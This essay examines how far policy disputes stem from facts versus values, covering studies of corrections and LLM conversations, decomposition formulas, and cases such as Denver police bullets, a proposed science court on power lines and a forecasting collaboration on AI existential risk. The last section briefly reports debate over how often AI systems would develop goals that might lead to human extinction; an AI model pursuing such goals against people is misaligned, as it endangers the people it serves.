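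A correction could also make people's beliefs more accurate but move their policy views in the opposite direction from the one expected. The 2006 immigration experiment seemed to show this, so Hopkins and colleagues designed the 2010 surveys to test for it. They found no consistent effect. This evidence suggests that strengthening a false claim is less of a concern than the correction wearing off or failing to change what people want done.

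### Arguing with a language model

A large language model can answer a reader's objections, unlike a printed correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the model argued against those reasons. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, describes the resulting drop in belief as large and durable and attributes it mainly to the facts the model presented. Later experiments applied the method to political questions.

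Some of these studies measured only beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports that conversations with a model reduced false beliefs about the 2020 election among Republicans who had endorsed claims of fraud. A University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, had less success, since most participants kept their original views. Even where belief fell, the results don't show whether people changed their minds about how to run elections.

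Two studies of climate change measured both people's beliefs and their support for action. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, people named their main reservation, such as that climate change has natural causes, and a model responded mostly with facts, rarely appealing to values. They became much less sure of the reservation and more willing to make sacrifices for the climate, but their general beliefs and attitudes shifted only a little. After a month, 35 to 40 percent of the effect remained. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* found smaller effects. Skeptics in its first experiment (949 people) lost some confidence in their views after talking to ChatGPT, and the second experiment (333 people) also found a modest rise in support for climate policies. The change in skepticism did not last, and doubling the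 length of the conversation made no difference.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compares facts with other ways of changing people's minds. In one condition, a model corrected misconceptions about refugees. In another, it led participants through a first-person role-play. The table gives the changes in percentage points, relative to people who chatted with a model about everyday life. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

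| | Correction, UK | Role-play, UK | Correction, Kenya | Role-play, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General perceptions of refugees | –0.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to support refugees | 1.1 | 9.7* | 6.9* | 12.6* |
| Endorsement of refugee policies | 1.3 | 5.7* | 6.4* | 6.0* |

Among the 554 British participants, the role-play changed policy views but the factual correction did not. Among the 250 Kenyans, the correction changed policy views about as much as the role-play did. The countries may really differ, but the Kenyan groups were small, and a 5-point gap between the British and Kenyan corrections could be due to chance. In another British study with a two-week follow-up, the effects were weaker and not statistically significant.

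It is unclear whether the British participants accepted the facts and kept their policy views anyway, because the questions on perceptions covered things like how threatening refugees seem, not the misconceptions that the model had corrected. The correction may have persuaded people of facts that didn't matter to them, or it may not have persuaded them at all. The role-play results also show that verdicts can change without any clear change in what people think refugees are like, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that a fact caused the change.

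The same caution applies to *DeliberationBench* (2026), which found that 4,088 conversations with language models shifted people's views on a wide range of policy questions. The shifts came from discussing the specific issue, not just from talking to a model, but a discussion can change how people weigh their values as well as what they believe about the facts.

A conversation can also correct people's beliefs about their opponents without settling the policy dispute. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Their estimates of that party's views on environmental policy became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and they felt more warmly toward its members. Those whose estimates improved most also warmed most. The study's outcome was people's feelings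 toward the other party, which could improve without anyone changing their mind about the environment.

### Why an unchanged verdict doesn't prove a value disagreement

Suppose Nora opposes speed cameras and thinks they save no lives. She then reads a study that convinces her they would save one life a year in her town, but she still opposes them.

Perhaps she objects to the cameras because they record who drove where, and the number of lives saved was never her reason. That would suggest, but not prove, that she and the cameras' supporters disagree about values, since she may object to the record only because she expects the police to misuse it. Or she may have other factual reasons, such as a belief that cameras cause crashes by making drivers brake suddenly. She might also be willing to accept cameras that saved three lives a year, in which case the correction was too small to change her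 vote. Or she may be able to repeat the study's figure without believing it. A survey that recorded only her estimate and her vote could not distinguish these explanations.

The second explanation is plausible for many political opinions. Ellsworth and Ross's respondents endorsed every argument on their side, so removing one would have left them with many others. People can also find new reasons when they lose an old one, and those who want to stay in good standing with their group have a motive to do so.

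Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, tested whether people who give up one objection to immigration replace it with another. They asked Americans what share of Mexican immigrants received food stamps, which are government aid for buying food. All participants learned that 8.6 percent of white Americans did, and some also learned that the figure for Mexican immigrants was 15.15 percent. The analysis covered 962 people. Those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates but became no more likely to favor increasing immigration. They also became no more worried about its effect on American culture, so they had not exchanged an economic objection for a cultural one.

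Rovelo and colleagues did find a change in what some people considered acceptable. Among those who had overestimated the most, people who hadn't seen the correction thought that about 43 percent of Mexican immigrants should be allowed to get food stamps, while those who had seen it said about 34 percent. The researchers interpret this as moving the goalposts, with people tightening their standard so that immigrants would still fail it. They call the result only suggestive, because they hadn't planned to analyze this group separately. But 34 percent is still more than twice the share who were really getting food stamps, so on average, immigrants easily met even the lower standard. People may just have concluded that fewer immigrants were poor than they had thought.

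The correction in this experiment may also have been too small. Participants read that Mexican immigrants were nearly twice as likely as white Americans to receive food stamps. Anyone who objected to immigrants' using more welfare than white Americans could accept that figure and keep the objection. The question about immigration offered five answers, but the analysis grouped them into two, wanting more immigration or not. Someone who went from wanting a large cut to wanting a small one would have counted as unchanged.

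Doubt is harder to detect, since even people paid for accuracy may just repeat the official figure. But trust affects whether a correction works. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans. Some had first read a warning that its training data favored the other party, and ChatGPT persuaded them less, although its instructions were the same. Facts may be especially open to doubt in moral arguments. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) found across a series of studies that people thought an opponent more rational when the opponent cited a personal experience rather than facts, partly because they doubted the experience less. The studies measured respect for opponents, though, not whether anyone changed sides.

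Researchers could rule out more of these explanations if, before correcting Nora's beliefs, they asked her what else she has against cameras, whose figures she would trust, and how many lives saved a year would change her vote. If she says that no number would, and still votes against the cameras once she believes they would save ten, her opposition probably doesn't depend on how many lives they save. If she says three, showing her a study that finds they save one does not yet test whether she and her opponents disagree about values.

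## How can one calculate how much of a dispute is factual?

A person can put a number on a value by saying how many lives speed cameras would have to save to be acceptable. With a few such numbers and each side's factual estimates, one can calculate how far apart the two sides are, how much of that distance comes from their factual beliefs, and whether either side would change its verdict if it accepted the other's estimates.

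### Verdicts as sums

The simplest model treats a verdict as a sum. For each thing a policy affects, multiply the effect a person expects by the weight that person gives to one unit of it, then add up the results:

score = (weight 1 × expected effect 1) + (weight 2 × expected effect 2) + …

Harms count as negative. The person supports the policy if the score is above zero and opposes it if the score is below. The expected effects are factual beliefs and the weights are values. When an effect is uncertain, its probability goes into the expected effect, as it did when Ruth and Omar voted on the solvent.

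Stantcheva built her tax surveys around a more elaborate model of this kind. In it, each respondent has a picture of the economy, including how strongly top earners react to taxes and what share of the revenue the government wastes. Each respondent also gives every person in the economy a weight, equal to the value the respondent places on giving that person one more dollar. The tax rate a respondent wants depends on both the picture and the weights, so two respondents may want different rates because their pictures, their weights, or both differ.

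Suppose sides A and B differ over one effect. Write *b* for a side's belief about its size and *w* for the weight. The gap between their two products splits exactly into two parts:

*w*A × *b*A − *w*B × *b*B = (average weight × difference in belief) + (average belief × difference in weight)

The first part is factual and the second is a matter of value. Multiplying out the right-hand side cancels the mixed terms, *w*A × *b*B and *w*B × *b*A, so the two parts add up to the full difference for that effect. Summing each part over every effect splits the whole gap between the two scores into a factual part and a value part.

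### Two versions of the speed camera dispute

Suppose A expects the cameras to save 10 lives a year and B expects them to save 2. Both give a life a weight of 1. They also agree on what the cameras will record, but A thinks the loss of privacy is as bad as losing 4 lives a year, and B thinks it is as bad as losing 5. A's score is 10 − 4 = +6, and B's is 2 − 5 = −3.

The gap is 9 points. The difference over lives accounts for 1 × 8 = 8 of them, which are factual because both sides value a life equally. The difference over privacy accounts for the other point, which is a matter of value because both sides expect the same record.

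In the swap test, A would use B's beliefs and its own values, score the cameras at 2 − 4 = −2, and oppose them. With A's beliefs and its own values, B would score them at 10 − 5 = +5 and support them. Either side would change its verdict if it adopted the other's beliefs, so the dispute would end whichever side turned out to be right about the facts.

Now suppose B thinks the loss of privacy is as bad as losing 12 lives. B then scores 2 − 12 = −10, and 8 points of the 16-point gap come from facts and 8 from values. If B's facts are right, A scores −2 as before and objects too. But if A's facts are right, B scores 10 − 12 = −2 and still objects. The value remainder therefore exists only if A is right about the cameras, even though each side's values are the same in both cases.

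The value remainder can therefore depend on which factual beliefs the two sides come to share. A wants the cameras if they save more than 4 lives a year, and B wants them only if they save more than 12. If both come to believe the number is between 4 and 12, they still disagree about the cameras. If they agree it is above 12, both want the cameras, and if they agree it is below 4, neither does.

In the first version, the two sides vote differently only if the number of lives saved is between 4 and 5. If a study found 4.5, A would be at +0.5 and B at −0.5, so they would still vote against each other. The swap test covers only two sets of facts, and the truth may match neither, so it helps to ask for each side's break-even point too.

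### Why the formula uses averages

The calculation is harder when two sides disagree about both the size of an effect and how much weight it deserves. Suppose B expects 2 lives saved, as before, but gives a life half the weight that A does. A's product is 10 and B's is 1, a gap of 9. If we start from B's position and change the belief first, the 8 extra lives add 4 points at B's weight of 0.5, and raising the weight then adds 5. If we raise the weight first, that adds 1 point and the extra lives then add 8. The factual part is 4 or 8 depending on the order, because the same difference in belief counts for more when each life has more weight. Averaging the two orders gives 6 points of fact and 3 of value, as the formula does.

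Economists face this problem when they study wages. The *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition* splits a gap between two groups, such as men's and women's pay, into a part that comes from differences in characteristics, such as experience, and a part that comes from differences in what employers pay for those characteristics. In a dispute, beliefs take the place of characteristics and weights take the place of pay rates. The original method changes one factor first and gives it either none or all of the joint effect, which is 4 points in the example. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that when the joint effect is large, these two choices can give very different results.

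*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) shows that the averaged version is also a *Shapley value*. This rule from game theory divides what several players earn together by giving each player the average of what that player adds over every order in which they could join. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) made it the basis of a general method for splitting up economic quantities. According to *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), no other method meets four conditions at once: the parts add up to the whole, the order makes no difference, a factor that never affects the result gets zero, and the split is linear in the quantity being divided.

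Political scientists have also used such methods. In *Insights from the Blinder–Oaxaca Decomposition on Polarization in the US Senate*, Butler separated polarization due to voters changing their positions from polarization due to senators changing how they respond to voters.

But averaging two estimates can hide how much they differ. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) examined deaths among intensive care patients with moderately raised heart rates. The death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. When they used the link between condition on admission and death found among women, the men's different condition added 2.1 points to the gap. When they used the link found among men, it reduced the gap by 0.7 points, although that figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The average of the two estimates,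 an increase of 0.7 points, would suggest that condition hardly mattered. Statistically significant reversals were rare with ordinary linear regression, occurring in 2 of the 139 sets of patients they tried, but were more common with complex models.

The same thing can happen in a dispute. Suppose A expects 8 more lives saved than B does, but also expects officials to misuse the record 80 more times a year. A counts a misuse as one-twentieth of a life, and B counts it as one-fifth. By A's weights, A's beliefs are 4 points more favorable to the cameras than B's (8 − 4 = 4). By B's weights, they are 8 points less favorable (8 − 16 = −8), so persuading B of A's facts would make B more opposed. Averaging the two results gives a factual part of −2 points, which doesn't show either effect. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report the results in both directions, which makes sense here too.

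### What share of the gap is factual, and who would change sides

The factual share of the gap measures how much of the distance between two scores comes from factual disagreement. The swap test shows whether a score crosses zero. These measures can give very different impressions of the same dispute, because a small change can move a score across zero and a huge one can leave it on the same side. The table adds two more versions of the camera dispute to the first two. A life has a weight of 1 in all four versions.

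| Lives A expects, and A's privacy cost | Lives B expects, and B's privacy cost | Factual share of the gap | A's score on B's facts | B's score on A's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4 | 2, 5 | 89% | −2 (changes) | +5 (changes) |
| 10, 4 | 2, 12 | 50% | −2 (changes) | −2 (stays) |
| 100, 4 | 5, 6 | 98% | +1 (stays) | +94 (changes) |
| 5, 4 | 3, 100 | 2% | −1 (changes) | −95 (stays) |

In the third dispute, 98 percent of the gap is factual, but even if B is right that the cameras save only 5 lives, A will still support them and B will still oppose them. In the last dispute, only 2 percent of the gap is factual, but if B's estimate is right, A will change sides and the two will agree.

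The two measures are connected, though. The factual part minus the value part equals B's score on A's facts minus A's score on B's facts. So if the factual part is larger, at least one side would change its verdict if it accepted the other's facts, and if the value part is larger, at least one side would not. One can't tell from the share which side that is, or whether the dispute would end if a particular side were right about the facts.

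The share also depends on the unit of measurement. In the second dispute, both sides gave a life a weight of 1, and the factual share was 50 percent. One could just as well set each side's weight for the loss of privacy at 1 and measure lives against it, which would make the factual share 57 percent without changing anyone's beliefs or priorities. The result of the swap test is the same in either unit, since dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

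Percentages can be even more misleading when the two parts have opposite signs, as Audoly and colleagues warn in a footnote about decompositions in general. Suppose A expects the cameras to save 10 lives and counts the loss of privacy as 8, while B expects them to save 2 and counts it as 4. The scores are +2 and −2. The gap of 4 is made up of 8 points of fact and −4 of value, or 200 percent and −100 percent. A cares more about privacy than B does but supports the cameras because A expects them to save many more lives. Reporting the two parts in points is clearer.

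### Which terms count as facts

Before anyone can add up the factual terms, someone has to decide which terms are factual. Stantcheva's figures show how much can depend on that. She attributes the gap between Republicans and Democrats on income tax to the following factors, along with some smaller ones:

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Trust in government | 23% |
| Whether inequality is a serious problem | 21% |
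| Whether high earners are entitled to keep their income | 21% |
| Whether tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone | 8% |
| Whether higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% |
| Unexplained | 18% |

The two beliefs about economic effects are plainly factual, and together they account for 15 percent. Trust in government is partly a belief about what officials do with the money, but Stantcheva's measure also covers how much people think the government should do. Counting it as factual raises the total to 38 percent. Her measure of whether inequality is a serious problem combines estimates of how unequal incomes are with opinions about whether that is bad. Adding it raises the total to 59 percent. The total changes only because more measures are counted as factual, so calling a dispute "mostly factual" means little unless the researcher lists what was counted.

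### Getting the weights

People can usually estimate roughly how many lives a camera saves, but few have ever worked out how many lives their privacy is worth. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another, and lists twelve common mistakes people make in judging it.

The weight people give to privacy should depend on how much privacy is at stake. A record deleted after a day should count for less than one kept for ten years, so asking people to rate the importance of privacy from 1 to 10 won't produce a usable weight. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which people's direct ratings of importance did not change with the range of possible outcomes. Asking people to make trade-offs worked better, though their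 answers still changed less with the range than they should have.

The way someone asks about a trade-off also affects the answer. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to trade off features of apartments. The weights people gave the features depended on whether the questions compared each feature with their most important one or their least important one. Using both comparisons reduced the bias. On this evidence, B's figure for the loss of privacy might be 5 when an interviewer starts from lives and different when the interviewer starts from privacy.

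Errors like these matter more in some disputes than in others. Suppose B's true privacy cost could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the stated figure. In the first camera dispute, it would be between 2.5 and 7.5, and B would support the cameras on A's facts at any value in that range. In the second, it would be between 6 and 18, and B's score on A's facts could be anywhere from +4 to −8. A mediator could rely on the first result but would have to ask B more questions about the second.

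### Effects that don't add up

In the model, each effect counts separately, but people's concerns often interact. A resident may tolerate a record of every journey if it helps save lives, and resent it much more if it achieves nothing. How much the loss of privacy matters to that person depends on how many lives the cameras save, so no single number can represent it.

Despite this problem, a dispute can be split into fact and value, because the calculation needs only four scores, however each side arrived at them. These are each side's score on its own facts and its score on the other side's facts. The factual part is the average of how much A's score falls when A adopts B's facts and how much B's score rises when B adopts A's.

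Dividing the factual part among separate beliefs is much harder. It means swapping the beliefs one at a time in every possible order, and ten beliefs already give 1,024 combinations. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping related factors to keep the work manageable. Grouping also helps with a second problem, since swapping one belief without the others can produce a set of beliefs that nobody would hold. Suppose A thinks that the cameras save ten lives because drivers slow down. If B takes on the ten lives but goes on believing that nobody slows down, B's new picture makes no sense, and B's verdict on it tells us little. (A mediator who wants to know which belief to investigate first would also have to consider how likely each is to turn out wrong, which value-of-information measures take into account.)

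### Rights

Weights like those Sun and colleagues studied assume that a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. Some people reject that assumption for rights. A resident may believe that the state must never track people who have done nothing wrong, however many lives it would save. No finite weight on privacy can represent this view. Entering a very large number instead makes the value part of the gap so large that the factual share falls close to zero.

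Facts still matter to such a person, because whether the cameras violate the right is partly a factual question. If the cameras photograph only speeding cars and keep nothing about the rest, the resident may have no objection. A factual belief can therefore decide the verdict, even though the number of lives saved has no effect on it. The swap test can handle this case because it requires only a verdict on each set of facts, but the swap has to include beliefs about what the cameras record as well as how many lives they save.

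### Beliefs adjusted to fit the verdict

The most serious difficulty is that people may misreport the beliefs and values behind their verdict. In the first camera dispute, B claims to expect 2 lives saved and to rate the loss of privacy at 5. Suppose B really expects 10 lives saved, the same as A, and rates the loss of privacy at 12. B's true score is then −2, and the true gap of 8 points comes entirely from values. B may misreport both figures because the council seems more likely to listen to doubts about safety than to complaints about privacy. Using B's stated answers, we would calculate that the dispute is 89 percent factual and wrongly expect B to support the cameras on learning that they save 10 lives, which B already believes.

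Motivated reasoning can have the same effect without dishonesty, and Stantcheva acknowledges that it may have shaped her respondents' answers. The calculation could instead overstate how much of a dispute is about values if people exaggerate how much they care about privacy to avoid arguing about a study they can't refute.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem with an experiment that changes some people's beliefs and measures how their verdicts change, since this doesn't require people to know why they want what they want. Hurst, Simon and Ricks (2024), in *Public Good Perceptions and Polarization*, gave taxpayers information about how much society gains from spending on public higher education. The information narrowed the gap between the parties' ideal policies by up to 32 percent. That percentage isn't the factual share of the dispute, because the parties may still have disagreed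 about other facts, and the same information can have different effects on people who reason differently.

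## What happened when people tried to separate facts from values in real disputes?

The speed camera calculations start from each side's written factual estimates and weights, but people in real disputes rarely state their views that way. In the 1970s, two psychologists collected estimates and weights separately during a dispute in Denver over which bullets the city's police should use. Soon afterwards, a sociologist tried to get hostile scientists to agree on a list of the facts they disputed about power lines. In 2023, forecasters and AI experts spent eight weeks looking for the beliefs that divided them over the risks of AI.

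### Police bullets in Denver

In 1974, the Denver police department decided to replace its round-nosed bullets because they lacked *stopping effectiveness*, the ability to incapacitate people so that they can't shoot back. The police chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact, and argued that they would stop people more reliably, penetrate less deeply and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and would cause worse injuries. Both sides looked for ballistics experts who would support them.

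Even the legal argument was confused. According to *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal study from the same period, opponents said the laws of war prohibited the new bullets. Others answered that the same laws also prohibited the traditional police bullet, because they allowed only full-jacketed bullets.

In their 1976 account, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought the debate over police bullets was going badly because everyone was arguing about particular bullets. Someone who says "We should buy the hollow-point" is making one claim about what the bullet does and another about what a police bullet ought to do. City officials were judging ballistics without any training in it, and ballistics experts were recommending policy, which was not their job.

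Hammond and Adelman first asked the policy makers what mattered to them in a bullet. The answers came down to stopping effectiveness, the chance of serious injury, and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each of these, and officials and citizens decided how much weight each should get. Hammond and Adelman scored each bullet by combining the ratings with the weights.

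Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the experts rate three bullets from 0 to 100, where a higher number is always better.

| | Old bullet | Bullet A | Bullet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping effectiveness | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Low risk of serious injury | 50 | 20 | 65 |
| Low danger to bystanders | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| Score if all three count equally | 43 | 47 | 63 |
| Score if stopping counts for 80%, the others for 10% each | 34 | 77 | 61 |
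| Score if stopping counts for 20%, the others for 40% each | 46 | 38 | 64 |

People who care mostly about stopping effectiveness will choose A, and the others will choose B. But everyone should prefer B to the old bullet, because it is better in all three respects.

Hammond and Adelman gave the three concerns equal weight and identified a bullet for the Denver police that improved on the old one in all three: it had greater "stopping effectiveness" and was less likely to injure people seriously or endanger bystanders. The police department and the city council both accepted it, and the police began using it.

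This was possible because the concerns depended on different physical properties. Stopping effectiveness was closely related to the width of the entry wound, and harm to bystanders to how deeply the bullet penetrated, so the city could get more stopping effectiveness without more harm to bystanders. The officials could go on disagreeing about how much an officer's safety matters compared with a suspect's, because the new bullet was better than the old one for both.

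The weights did matter for choosing among the bullets that beat the old one. Equal weights are a value judgment like any other. In Denver, the experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders matched almost perfectly, so counting each as a third of the score was nearly the same as counting one kind of harm as two-thirds. Someone who put officers' safety first might have chosen a different bullet.

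### Finding people's weights

To find someone's weights, Hammond usually asked them to judge many described cases, then calculated which weights would best reproduce their judgments. The calculated weights can differ from the ones people say they use. But Reilly and Doherty found that people can often pick out their own weights from a set that includes other people's, so a mediator could show participants their calculated weights and ask whether they recognize them.

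This method also revealed that inconsistent judgment can cause disagreement, apart from any difference over facts or values. In one kind of experiment, pairs of people who had learned to interpret the same clues differently solved a series of problems together and saw the correct answer each time. Their ways of weighing the clues became more alike, but they kept disagreeing because they applied their new weights inconsistently. In a 1976 review of these experiments, Brehmer attributed more of the remaining conflict to inconsistency than to differences in their weights. The clues were evidence about a fact, but people could apply their values just as inconsistently. Two officials who agree on how much bystanders matter might still give opposite verdicts on a bullet, and an observer would take that for a value disagreement. Asking each official about the same case twice would help the observer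 catch this mistake.

### Criticisms of the Denver procedure

Adelman later concluded that policy makers should make the value judgments and technical experts the factual ones. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) rejects such a clean division. It argues that scientists' own values enter their analyses, and that these values should reflect the public's when the analyses inform policy. It therefore concludes that citizens should have influence over the technical work as well as the final choice.

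The objection applies to Denver, though it wasn't written about the city. To rate a bullet's chance of causing serious injury, someone has to decide which injuries are serious. The facts were also less settled than a single set of ratings suggests. The federal study mentions medical examiners who saw no difference between the wounds from different types of bullet. A panel that included them might have rated the bullets differently, and the new bullet might not have looked better in every respect.

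The procedure was also limited to the question of which bullet to buy. Whether a more damaging bullet is justified depends partly on when officers may shoot, but nobody was considering different rules for shooting. These criticisms show that the experts' half of the work contained value judgments, but they don't show that the city chose the wrong bullet. Hammond and Adelman could have tested how much those judgments mattered by letting each side choose its own panel of experts and comparing the recommendations.

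The agreement in Denver did not make such methods routine there. Researchers later offered similar help to a task force planning how to reduce the city's air pollution. Many members doubted that they needed help with values, but it was the staff in charge of planning who refused the offer, because they thought it might slow the process and take up staff time.

### The science court

In Denver, experts could rate the bullets for everyone, but in many technical disputes the experts are themselves the opponents. The *science court*, an idea associated with the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, was meant for those disputes. Scientists on each side would argue about the facts before a panel of scientist judges, who would rule only on the facts and leave the policy decision to others.

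Before the hearing, a referee would ask each side for its factual claims and evidence, find out which claims the other side accepted, and try to mediate the rest. If this step fails, the judges will have nothing clear to judge. Opponents in such disputes are usually hostile, and the referee has no power to make them cooperate. Mazur argued that factual claims need to be free only of blatant evaluations. He tested the referee's role by acting as referee in a dispute over power lines.

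Citizens' groups in upstate New York and Minnesota opposed new very high-voltage transmission lines. They feared that the lines' electromagnetic fields were dangerous, objected to utility companies forcing farmers to sell land for the lines, and worried that the lines would encourage the building of nuclear power plants. In Minnesota, protesters fought with national guardsmen at the construction sites.

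Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, two scientists at a hospital in Syracuse, New York, had argued against the lines at public hearings. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who had argued that the fields were not hazardous. He introduced himself as neutral and asked for help listing the facts in dispute. He later described the results in the chapter he wrote with Marino and Becker, so one side of the dispute helped write the account, although Mazur acted independently of them during the exchange.

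Only the two critics produced a list. The pro-line experts commented on it, and most of them called it vague and untestable.

| The critics' first claims | The problem |
|---|---|
| Fields of this type can cause biological effects in people. | "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and an opponent would have to prove that no effect is possible. |
| The fields around high-voltage lines are likely to cause biological effects in people exposed to them. | Nobody had said how probable an effect must be to count as "likely". |
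| Nobody can show that any such effect is harmless. | An opponent would have to prove that there is no hazard at all. |

The critics started with what the fields "can" do because they believed that one of the pro-line experts considered such effects impossible. When Mazur asked, the expert denied holding that view, so this part of the dispute ended without any research. The two sides had been opponents from 1974 to 1977 with almost no direct contact, and nobody had asked them to compare their positions point by point.

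The critics' revised list was much more specific. It concerned people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a particular design. The critics predicted that these people would be more likely than a similar unexposed group to differ in growth, stress, nervous system and heart function, and behavior. They named ways of measuring each of these, such as height, blood pressure, brain waves and reaction time. Researchers could now refute the claim by comparing the two groups and finding no more difference than chance would produce, instead of having to prove that an effect was impossible.

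Two of the pro-line experts now found the claims specific enough to judge, and disagreed with them. The fourth did not comment, and the third still thought the claims were almost impossible to judge. He noted that the measurements were only examples, so if none of them showed a difference, the critics could ask for others. He suggested that the critics list every measurement in advance and state the field strength and exposure time more exactly.

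Another reason for this advice is statistical. The revised list contains about 18 measurements. If the fields did nothing and researchers tested each measurement at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent, assuming the measurements were independent. Critics could then cite any measurement that differed, while their opponents cited the rest. Mazur recognized that the list should also include what results would count as a test.

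The revision also left out whether the lines were dangerous, which was what residents wanted to know. A difference in brain waves or reaction time isn't necessarily harmful. The first list at least addressed hazards, though badly. A science court could have ruled on every claim in the second list and left people to decide which differences were bad enough to matter. That is a sensible division of the question, but a ruling on the facts would not have told residents whether the lines were safe.

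### Why the experts refused to debate

Mazur could not persuade the two sides to debate the revised claims, because the pro-line experts as a group refused to take part in a science court. One said that "the adversary approach...is anti-science". Another objected to Marino personally and called his arguments "sophistic". Others feared that a public hearing might give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, or that an untried court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences and so affect the country's electricity supply.

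The objection to adversaries is serious. MacCoun (1998) discusses Thibaut and Walker's theory, which recommends neutral investigation when people only want to find the truth, and an adversarial contest when their interests conflict and they need a fair way to decide. Many issues that social scientists study involve both a search for truth and conflicting interests, as did the power line dispute.

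MacCoun points out that adversarial trials have features that scientific disputes usually lack. In a trial, everyone knows the lawyers are advocates, both sides appear, and a judge or jury decides by an agreed standard of proof. A science court could have supplied all of these features. But trials also work better when one side is right or the truth lies somewhere between the two, and no court can ensure that. MacCoun sees little evidence in the history of science that the truth is usually among the positions people are defending at the time.

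Mazur attributed the refusal mostly to politics. The pro-line experts had the more established position, so a public debate was more likely to help their opponents than them. He concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals and only secondarily about the science. His explanation fits what the experts wrote, but it doesn't prove that they were insincere. An expert who honestly thinks a claim is worthless also has a reason not to publicize it.

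Mazur still thought a science court would be useful, because its report could influence people who had not yet taken a side. For example, if the court found reason to doubt that adding fluoride to drinking water is safe, people who had not been involved before would probably join the opposition. *Recasting Science*, by contrast, describes relying on science to settle disputes as a political tactic that threatens to undermine democratic decision-making. That danger is smaller if the judges rule only on claims as narrow as those in the revised list, because this leaves most of the decision open.

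### Forecasters and AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem of refusal by recruiting people who were willing to take part. In April and May 2023, it ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

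The participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The disagreement was factual because it was about a forecast, although nobody can check the answer soon.

There were 22 participants, 11 on each side. The skeptics were two experts in relevant fields and nine *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

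| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
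| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's forecast fell by 5 percentage points, but the arguments may have contributed little to the change. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. At the end of the project, the two groups' forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 160.

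Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the forecasters still disagreed, since both groups summarized each other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys. By contrast, Mazur's opponents had been wrong about what at least one of the other side's experts believed, and correcting that error removed part of their dispute.

The skeptics and the concerned group also agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The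 concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics tended to distrust.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The last row of the table covers the death of half of humanity and very low well-being, as well as extinction. The skeptics spread their 30 percent over the next thousand years, while the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100. The apparent size of a factual disagreement can therefore depend on the date and outcomes specified in the question. One reader of the summary objected to its focus on extinction, which the reader considered much less likely than other terrible outcomes of AI.

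People whose forecasts differ widely can also still largely agree on what to do. Some skeptics considered even their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. Anyone who would act on a risk of 0.1 percent would act on either group's final forecast.

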